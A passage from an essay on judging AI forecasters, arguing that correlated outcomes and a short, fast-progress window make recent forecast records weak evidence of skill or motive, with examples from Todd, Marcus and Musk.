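Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Marcus cites weak productivity figures from the San Francisco Fed as evidence that AI has barely changed the economy. The same forecasters could therefore be far too cautious about benchmarks and roughly right about the economy. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

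A leader may predict AI's abilities almost correctly and still expect the resulting changes much too soon. This matters most to investors and governments, who care more about profits and jobs than test scores.

### Why one fast period settles little

The scored forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI results chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, multiplying these would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four results. If one surprise was enough to cause them all, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%, the forecast for the least likely result.

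Todd's review has the same weakness, because it covers only 18 months, during which AI improved quickly. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have done well then, whether their forecasts came from careful analysis, inside information or a wish to raise money. If progress had stalled in 2025, Marcus would look like the best forecaster and Todd would look credulous. To tell good judgement from a lucky habit, we would need to see which forecasters noticed the change during a period when AI slowed down.

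The errors don't reveal motives either. Marcus says Musk's forecasts miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". Musk's dates for driverless cars have been too early for a decade, so bad luck is a poor explanation, and someone who cared only about accuracy would have named later dates by now. But a sincere optimist could also repeat the mistake for years, and Marcus himself remarks on how sincere Musk sounds.

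A forecaster can exaggerate and still predict a date that turns out to be too late. An executive who privately expects AI to reach some ability in 2030 but tells investors 2027 has exaggerated by three years, even if AI reaches it in 2026.
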